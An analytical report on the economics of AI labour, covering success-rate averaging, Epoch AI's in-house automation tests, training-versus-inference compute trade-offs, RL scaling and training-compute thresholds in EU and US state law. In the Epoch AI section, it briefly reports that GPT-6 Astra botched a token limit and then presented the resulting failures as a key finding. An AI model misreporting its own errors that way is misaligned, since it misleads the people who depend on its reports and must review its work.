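In an extreme case, a model always succeeds at half of its tasks and never at the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives $28 per task. The true cost is $14 per task for the first half, and the model can't complete the second half however much is spent. In VentureBeat's test, all four models fixed the easiest bug on every attempt, and none ever fixed the hardest one, in which two separate errors hid each other. Three of DeepSeek's four passes were on the easiest bug.

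Averages across whole professions have the same problem. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 long tasks in eleven fields. The best model passed 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO. An investment bank that used the 12% would calculate a cost for work that nearly every model failed completely. Other tasks can be done by cheaper models, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2.

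The break-even rule is useful when nobody can predict which tasks will succeed. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent at first matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The average project was worth about $583. At a 2.5% success rate, trying an agent first would have paid off only if running it and checking its work cost less than $15 in total. At 15.8%, the limit is $92, which buys about four hours of a freelancer's time at $23 an hour. This assumes all projects are equally likely to succeed, so a client who could pick out the easy ones would do better.

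### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid most of these problems by testing models on its own tasks and having its own staff judge the results. Epoch AI did this three times in 2026.

In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three parts of his job to AI. One was an article about how well people had forecast AI progress, for which he gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data and examples of earlier articles. After two rounds of feedback and around forty comments, he still felt he would be better off rewriting it from scratch. If each comment took two minutes, he spent 80 minutes on them. Epoch AI advertises a mid-level research job at $115,000 to $200,000 a year, so that time would have cost $77 to $133. Because he would still have had to write the whole article, using the model cost more than doing the task himself, which means the cost ratio was above 1.

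In the larger October version, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be comfortable automating the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

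Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results, so the 65% isn't a success rate and can't be used to turn a $14 attempt into a finished task for about $22. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer has to understand the experiment to catch an error like that, so checking this kind of work takes far longer than a glance.

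In November, Epoch AI tested two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Those two models also scored highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. With a success rate of zero, the cost per completed task can't be calculated, however cheap the tokens are.

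A flawed result can still save time if fixing it is quicker than starting over. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours at $75 an hour, or $600. If the model's draft costs $27 and the employee spends one hour checking it and three hours repairing it, the total is $327 and the cost ratio is 0.55. If the repairs take seven hours, the ratio is slightly above 1.

### Counting only the tasks a model already solves

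Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't do yet, but it lowers the average score. Cost estimates often have the opposite bias because they include only successes.

METR, quoted by caseymilkweed, calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than 10% of what the Google engineer would have cost. That figure excludes failed runs and the cost of identifying them.

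Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take an employee one hour at $100, or $10,000 in total. A model attempts all of them at $6 each and succeeds at 40. Counting only the successes, the model did $4,000 worth of work for $240, a cost ratio of 0.06. But the firm also paid $360 for the failed attempts, $1,000 to check all 100 results at $10 each, and $6,000 for employees to do the other 60 tasks. The whole job cost $7,600, so the ratio is 0.76 and the firm saved 24% instead of 94%. If it had known in advance which 40 tasks the model could do, it could have used the model on only those, checked the 40 results, and spent $6,640 in total.

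The bias is worse when an estimate covers work that no model can do yet, as caseymilkweed's did in counting how many white-collar workers the world's chips could replace. If the unsolved tasks need more compute than the solved ones, the chips would replace fewer people than estimated.

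## Trading training compute for inference compute

The compute an AI worker needs for a job depends partly on how much compute was used to train it. A developer can often train a model with less compute and reach the same performance by using more compute on every task the model does afterwards. An estimate of running costs therefore needs an exchange rate between training and inference compute, and the range over which that rate holds, because extra inference eventually stops helping.

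### How extra inference produces better answers

The most familiar method is longer reasoning. A model that writes out its steps can use earlier results in later ones and backtrack to correct mistakes.

A model can also make many attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

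A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. But the developer still has to find the right answer among the 50. Automatic tests can do this for computer programs, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematical proofs. For other work, the developer can take the most common answer or train another model, called a verifier, to score the attempts. Neither method is reliable, because the most common answer may be wrong and a verifier may give a high score to a wrong answer that looks right.

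Search applies the same selection to the steps of a solution. The verifier scores each step, and the system drops weak partial solutions and continues strong ones. Programs that play board games do something similar when they look several moves ahead.

These methods differ in cost and speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared longer reasoning with majority voting among several attempts on 500 competition maths problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel. A firm that needs answers quickly may therefore pay for more tokens than the task requires.

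Most of the evidence comes from maths, programming and games, where answers are easy to check. In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord expects extra inference to help most on such tasks. He also expects gains on work that people do by slow, methodical reasoning, and on work that takes people a long time.

### Early measurements on a board game

The first careful measurement of this tradeoff came before reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, which combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that learns by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the models at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million matches.

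For the largest board, 9×9, Jones then varied how many positions a trained model searched before each move, from 1 to 512. A model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute per game. The trade ended when the search reached the minimum of one position.

Jones had expected compute at test time to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised by how easily one replaced the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

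Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended Jones's experiments and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on how good the player is. For weak players, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took about 40 times the inference compute. Near perfect play, 13 times the inference compute could offset a 40-fold cut in training compute, because larger networks alone couldn't reach that level. There was no trade-off at perfect play itself.

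### Early measurements on language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also analysed published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote large numbers of candidate programs for competition problems. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, extra inference could replace at most ten times the training, and this took about 28 times the inference. When it could submit all its candidates, up to a million times the inference could replace a thousand times the training, a worse rate of 100 times the inference for each tenfold reduction in training.

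The figure of a million comes from extending the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, the accuracy of Google's Minerva model levelled off even when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in the larger figure for this reason.

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" estimated that, for most language tasks, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute would save about 1 OOM of training compute. Tasks that need a specific fact were an exception, since a model can't work out by reasoning what it never learned. For tasks with several reasoning steps, the paper estimated that 2 to 3 OOM of extra inference would save about 2 OOM of training. Combining techniques would help less than the sum of their separate effects, because some of them work in the same way.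 The paper had too little data to measure the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, which is now the main way of spending extra inference.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment directly on a language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, using 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained one copy of the model to revise its wrong answers and a verifier to score the steps of a solution. They also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

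The best method depended on the level. Search helped on levels 3 and 4, but more search made the results worse on levels 1 and 2 because it found solutions that the verifier overrated, such as ones ending in repetitive steps. No method made much progress on level 5. When the model revised its answers without a way to select the best version, it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

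Choosing the best method for each difficulty level let 16 attempts do nearly as well as 64, using up to four times less compute. That reduction doesn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty.

Snell and colleagues then compared the model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered without extra inference. They gave both the same total compute over their lifetimes. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much for each token it writes. The smaller model can spend the difference on inference, which lets it multiply its inference by:

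14 + 3 × 13 ÷ R

Here R is the number of tokens the model writes over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. The 3 is there because a token costs about three times as much compute in training as in use. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R:

| R | Extra inference the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When R, the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens, was low, the smaller model usually did better on easy and medium problems. The larger model was usually better when R was high or the problems were the hardest. A commercial model quickly reaches a high R. If a model trained on 20 trillion tokens wrote all of the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, its R would pass 22 in a little over three weeks. More training is therefore often cheaper for a system meant to replace many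 workers.

Six months after Snell and colleagues published their results, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters, using search and a verifier, beat a model with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. However, maths problems with a single correct answer suit search unusually well, and a verifier for a legal brief would be much harder to train.

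### Measurements on newer models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares recent models grouped by training compute and tokens used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 OOM of extra inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 OOM. The comparison also counts tokens, not FLOP. Models with less training compute are usually smaller and do less arithmetic per token, so the gap in compute is probably narrower. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, so some of the difference may come from better training methods.

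OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did. But on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage per token was generally greater on harder benchmarks, so extra inference is a poorer replacement for training on harder tasks.

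A developer can also make the opposite trade by training a small model on far more data than usual, which raises the one-time training cost but makes every later token cheaper. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Following it produces the best model for a given amount of training compute, but the rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model.

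In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included inference compute when working out the best model size and amount of training data. Suppose a developer allows 140 billion FLOP of inference for each token of an answer. That is enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten attempts by a model with 7 billion. Using 106 small models and eight simple tasks, Roberts and colleagues found that the best choice under such a budget is a much smaller model, trained on many more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained some models this way, which did better than the standard ones.

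Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and they measured success by pass@k, which assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Published models have nonetheless been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla recommendation, by about 42% a year according to Ruiloba Portilla's estimate. Anyone who uses that recommendation to estimate a model's size from its training compute is therefore likely to overestimate the cost of its tokens.

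### Ord's rule of thumb

In the Forethought essay, Ord suggested a simple way to combine both kinds of compute:

effective OOMs = training OOMs + 0.7 × inference OOMs

The result is the model's effective training compute, the amount of pre-training compute a model without extra inference would need to perform as well. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Laws that identify powerful models by their training compute can therefore miss models that use extra inference.

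For running costs, the reverse calculation is more useful. A model trained with one OOM less compute needs 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, OOM of extra inference compute to perform as well, which is about 27 times as much. A model trained with two OOM less needs about 720 times as much.

| Source | Task | Extra inference to replace ten times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programming, ten candidates submitted | 28 times |
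| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programming, any correct candidate counts | 100 times, partly extrapolated |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14 times as many tokens |
| Ord's rule | Tasks that benefit from inference | 27 times |

The 0.7 lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent evidence. Ord (2025) later gave only a range in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in which ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Making up for ten times less pre-training therefore takes about 100 times more inference at the low end and ten times more at the high end. A task that costs $1 with the better-trained model might cost $10 to $100 with the less-trained one.

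In Ord's formula, the 27 multiplies a model's own normal level of inference. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training has about a third of the parameters. If it writes 27 times as many tokens, it uses only eight or nine times the compute of the larger model. Jones measured inference compute itself, as did Villalobos and Atkinson, and on their definition the cost rises by the full factor. A cost estimate that doesn't say which definition it uses could be wrong by a factor of three.

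### Where the rule stops working

The formula puts no upper limit on effective training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given a trillion times the usual inference would have an effective training compute above 10³² FLOP, but no real model could make use of that much inference. Ord warns that many techniques plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the normal inference might waste most of it.

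Extra attempts may help little because the model has almost no chance of finding the answer. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts give it a 0.1% chance. Snell and colleagues saw this on their hardest problems. Selection can also limit the gains. When only ten candidates can go forward, more attempts produce more wrong answers that look right, and beyond some point further attempts add nothing.

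Ruiloba Portilla found that scores reached a plateau as token use increased in every half-year of model releases. On most benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before reaching the plateau, but the models that used the most tokens often didn't score highest. OpenAI's o3 appears to have raised this limit considerably. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it kept improving while using up to 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time. But o3 also had more training than o1-mini, so inference compute doesn't explain the whole improvement.

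Even below the plateau, each gain in score multiplies the cost, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out. Ord finds that 100 times more inference typically raises a reasoning model's benchmark score from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, every ten points multiply the cost by a little more than two. The last 20 points usually cost more because the curve flattens near the top, and an employer who needs a worker to be right 99% of the time has to pay for most of them.

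For a cost estimate, it is therefore safer to run the model on the actual task at two or three levels of inference compute and see whether the results are still improving. If not, the 0.7 rule no longer applies, and only a better model will help.

### How much reinforcement learning is worth

Ord's rule assumes that all training compute is pre-training. Developers have since spent a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning (RL), which may improve a model by a different amount for the same compute. If RL gives a large improvement for its cost, a developer can pay for it once and keep running costs down. If it gives little, most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for on every task.

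Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argues that scaling up RL yields little improvement for the compute it uses. His main evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. The compute axes have no numbers, but Ord reads both as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised o1's accuracy on the AIME maths exam from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. Because the compute axes are logarithmic, the same gain from RL takes about twice as many orders of magnitude, so matching 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more RL.

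Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on another version of the exam rising from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match it, which fits the pattern because three is about the square root of ten. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, but this adds little evidence because Ord inferred the amount of RL in GPT-5 from the pattern he was testing.

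He then estimated how much more RL compute a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. Each such step used about 100 times more pre-training compute, which is equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching that with RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or about a million times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL has so far saved inference compute while adding little to total training compute, because developers started with so little RL. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, and saved users from paying for three times as many tokens. By July 2025, according to a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the RL for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as the pre-training. From there, using ten times as much RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thinks a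 further million-fold increase in RL compute is not feasible.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to this argument and accepts much of it. It agrees that inference often seems the more efficient way to spend compute on tasks a model can already solve with more inference, and that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have solved before, so those tasks have no measurable exchange rate between training and inference compute.

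Epoch AI's main objection is that the factor of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts without numbers. Better training methods could also change the slope. In one RL study that Epoch AI cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training bill. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so high running costs may not last.

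The objection about slopes could change the result substantially. If better methods doubled the RL slope in Ord's chart, a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. An improvement the size of a GPT generation would then take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more. That would still be very expensive once RL makes up half of training compute, though no longer absurd.

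Research on smaller models suggests that the gain from RL compute depends on how much pre-training a model has had. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points, but that number was larger for models with more pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text also gained more from RL after longer pre-training.

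Shen and colleagues also measured how often the chess models solved a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger models, RL barely changed this rate, though it clearly raised the success rate on the first attempt. On many puzzles, RL therefore taught the models to solve in one attempt what they could already solve in 16, so users no longer have to pay for 16 attempts and a way to choose among them. On the hardest puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never tried, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

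Ord's estimate of a million also assumes that a straight-line trend continues for six orders of magnitude. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits RL results with an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can't locate that ceiling without training long enough to get near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both kinds of curve and found that both matched the existing data almost perfectly. Their predictions for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but those for coding and planning were less accurate. Ord's million and a more optimistic figure of 1,000 are both far outside the range in which researchers have tested such forecasts.

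## Setting a training-compute threshold when inference can be scaled up

Forecasters estimate how much training compute a human-level system will need and when a developer will be able to afford it. Regulators set an amount of training compute above which developers must follow extra rules. Both rely on a single number, which becomes less reliable when a developer can make up for less training with more inference.

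### A curve instead of a number

Suppose a job needs an effective training compute of 10²⁸ FLOP. Under Ord's 0.7 rule, a developer could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP and run it normally, or train one with less and use more inference on every task. The requirement is therefore a curve relating training compute to the cost of doing the job.

Assumptions from the earlier sections are enough to estimate those prices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate the training compute of a large language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. With the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP has about 9 trillion parameters. If it does an hour of human work in 30,000 tokens, which is Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, that work takes about 5.5×10¹⁷ FLOP. The work costs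 about $1.50 on H100s that rent for $3 an hour and reach 30% of their peak speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compared with normal | Tokens per hour of human work | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1 times | 30,000 | $1.50 |
| 10²⁷ | 27 times | 800,000 | $13 |
| 10²⁶ | 720 times | 22 million | $110 |
| 10²⁵ | 19,000 times | 580 million | $930 |
| 10²⁴ | 520,000 times | 16 billion | $7,900 |

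The cost rises more slowly than the number of tokens because models with less training are smaller, so each token costs less. These prices leave out failed attempts and human checking.

A forecaster who names only 10²⁸ FLOP is describing only the first row of the table. A model trained with a sixtieth as much compute, about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP, could already match the $66.50 an hour that the median US software engineer costs.

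The lower rows are much less certain. The 10²⁶ model costs about $1,500 an hour if each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.5 orders of magnitude of training instead of 0.7, and $15 if it is worth a full order of magnitude. The curve also ends where extra inference stops helping. If that happens at 1,000 times the normal amount, a model trained with less than 8×10²⁵ FLOP can't do the job however much inference it uses.

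Speed is another limit. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy of the 10²⁶ model would need about 60 hours to write 22 million tokens. It could work as fast as a person only if it could split the work into many parallel attempts.

### Forecasting a date and a price

Adding dates to the curve requires an estimate of how fast training runs are growing. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and he thinks growth has slowed since. Suppose the largest run today were 10²⁶ FLOP and growth continued at fivefold a year. The job would cost $110 an hour now, $13 in about 17 months and $1.50 in just under three years. If training compute only doubled each year, the price would reach $13 in 3.3 years and $1.50 in 6.6 years. Cheaper chips and better training methods would bring these dates forward.

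Forecasters don't know how much training compute the job requires, so they usually spread their probability over a range, as Cotra did. They can keep those probabilities and report a price with each one. For example, if the largest training run in a given year is 10²⁷ FLOP, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the job needs 10²⁸ effective FLOP or less should also give a 50% chance that it costs $13 an hour or less that year. The chance that some system can do the job regardless of price is higher, because 1,000 times the normal inference would cover requirements up to about 1.3×10²⁹ FLOP.

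A forecaster who ignores inference scaling would not expect a capable system until a training run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP. That is too late for the first capable system, but it may be about right for when the work becomes cheap. The opposite mistake is to estimate the training requirement from reasoning models' scores and then apply the 0.7 rule, which counts the extra inference twice because those scores already include it.

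Developers also have to choose a point on the curve based on how much work they expect the model to do. In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord adds up the compute for training and all later use. He notes that a developer who wanted to answer only one question could generate trillions of tokens before the total changed much.

In this example, training with 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ saves compute overall after about 26 million hours of work. Training with 10²⁸ FLOP saves more only after about 2.2 billion hours, equivalent to 1.1 million people working for a year. A developer that wants to demonstrate a capability, or to use it in its own research, therefore has reason to start with less training and use more compute for inference.

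### The legal thresholds in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

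A developer above the line can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but it has to provide the evidence. The European Commission doesn't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a highly capable model. It can also designate a model below the line if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model wrote) if the data isn't public, even when the developer discards some of it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, then uses a model with 200 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of practice solutions and keeps the best tenth for further training. Writing the solutions takes 4×10²⁴ FLOP, which brings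 the total to 1.2×10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. Counting only the solutions it kept would give 8.4×10²⁴, below the threshold.

When developers add up training compute, they can leave out safety tests, exploratory research and the training of a larger model for distillation, so a distilled model may stay below the threshold. The total also covers only work done before deployment, so it stays the same if a customer makes a finished model reason 1,000 times longer.

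According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies a released model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching a model to reason for longer can take much less, about 1% in Ord's illustration of o1.

California and New York set their training-compute thresholds at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's, and place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article from April 2026.

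According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that Davis Wright Tremaine doesn't mention. This condition would make little difference for now, because 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $280 million at $3 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed.

Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Its training-compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Post-training can be a large part of that total, as it was for Grok 4, whose post-training Ord puts at about 10²⁶ FLOP.

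US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report models above the same 10²⁶ figure. The order is no longer in force, although Ord's February 2025 essay still lists it beside the EU's rule.

### Ord's argument against relying on these lines

Regulators based their thresholds on training compute because models trained with more of it had reliably been more capable. If developers can also gain capability through inference, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. Under the 0.7 rule, a model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, would need about 30 times its normal inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

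Users don't have to run the model this way all the time. Ord expects the threat to come at first from someone who uses perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks. In the table above, an hour of work from the 10²⁵ model costs $930, which is too much to replace an engineer, but a criminal group could still buy 100 hours for $93,000.

The risk should be greatest for work such as finding flaws in software, where a program can check each attempt.

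In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of governing AI through training-compute thresholds. He also rejected counting inference compute toward the threshold, because the law would then have to regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself.

In the October version, published by the research institute GovAI, Ord writes instead that inference scaling complicates thresholds but that regulators don't necessarily have to abandon them. He argues that heavily trained models also gain from extra inference, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most compute. He also gives more weight to the plateaus that limit what extra inference can do.

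Those reasons work well if a regulator wants to find the most capable current models, but less well if it worries about a fixed level of danger, since a model below the threshold can reach that level even while stronger models exist above it. The EU's rule mostly targets the most capable models, because the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that moves with the most advanced models. Illinois defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The February version is therefore the stronger objection to a threshold like Illinois's.

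### Keeping the line as a first filter

A threshold can still be useful if regulators use it to decide which models to examine. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. It values the measure partly because developers can estimate it easily before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

The EU could lower its threshold to account for inference, but it would have to lower it a long way. Under the 0.7 rule, 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more training. To catch every model that could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with that much extra inference, the threshold would have to be about 4×10²³ FLOP. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its guide to whether a model is general-purpose, so the stricter rules would apply to a large share of all general-purpose models.

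Ord suggests a narrower change, under which the rules would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP and models above about 10²⁴ FLOP that were trained to use a lot of inference. That distinction was clearer when few models could reason at length. Adjustable reasoning is now common in commercial models, so the lower threshold would apply to most new ones.

As training runs grow, regulators face pressure to raise their thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. Raising the EU's threshold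 to 10²⁶ FLOP would leave fewer models to supervise, but a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then escape the rules and still match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using 27 times its normal inference.

### Testing capabilities

Regulators could also test what a model can do. Ord's October report recommends assuming a large inference budget in such tests. He thinks the EU could do this under its existing law, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, while California's law doesn't allow it.

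The result of a test depends on how much inference the testers pay for. A model might fail a dangerous task with its normal amount of inference and succeed with 1,000 times as much. At the prices in the table, a test of 100 one-hour tasks would cost $11,000 for the 10²⁶ model and $790,000 for the 10²⁴ model. A regulator could afford this for a few suspicious models but not for every small one, so it would still need a way to choose which to test. It might also have to repeat the test after release, because users may find better ways to use inference with the same model.

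The choice of reasoning effort also matters in the EU's existing procedure, where a developer that wants an exemption can submit benchmark results. A score at low reasoning effort makes a model look weaker than it is. The Commission strongly advises developers to add details such as the number of parameters and the expected context length, but its list of examples doesn't include the amount of inference per task. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice for these models does require developers to take inference compute into account.

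### Regulating the company

Another option is to apply the rules to companies above a certain size. A company's duties would then stay the same however it divided its compute between training and inference, and they could also cover models it uses only internally. Ord worries that developers could use large amounts of inference to train much stronger models and keep them in-house, where the EU's rules don't require oversight. He thinks this may strengthen the case for regulating companies.

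Illinois has adopted part of this approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The pre-signing text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. By default, they must also send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

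But the Illinois law still applies a training-compute threshold first. A company with $10 billion in revenue has none of these duties if its largest model used 9×10²⁵ FLOP, however much inference it sells. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can do with AI. A startup with billions from investors but few customers avoids the heavier duties. Even for a company the law covers, the duties apply only to its models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The company must report a critical safety incident involving one of those models within 72 hours, but the law only encourages it to report incidents involving smaller models.

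## Judging whether the first human-level system will be too expensive to run widely

Some writers expect the first human-level system to be cheap and plentiful immediately, because the chips that trained it can run copies of it. Ord replies that each copy may need so much inference that only a few can run, each costing more than a person's wage.

### Running copies on the training chips

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that the chips needed to train a human-level system could run a huge number of copies of it. Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies uses the same reasoning. The calculation is:

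copies = training compute ÷ length of the training run in seconds ÷ FLOP/s per copy

A developer that trains a model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs chips that do about 6.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If a copy of the model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the same chips can run about 64,000 copies. At $3 an hour per H100 and 30% of peak speed, renting those chips for another 90 days costs about $1.4 billion. That is $10 per copy per hour, less than a sixth of the median US software engineer's hourly pay.

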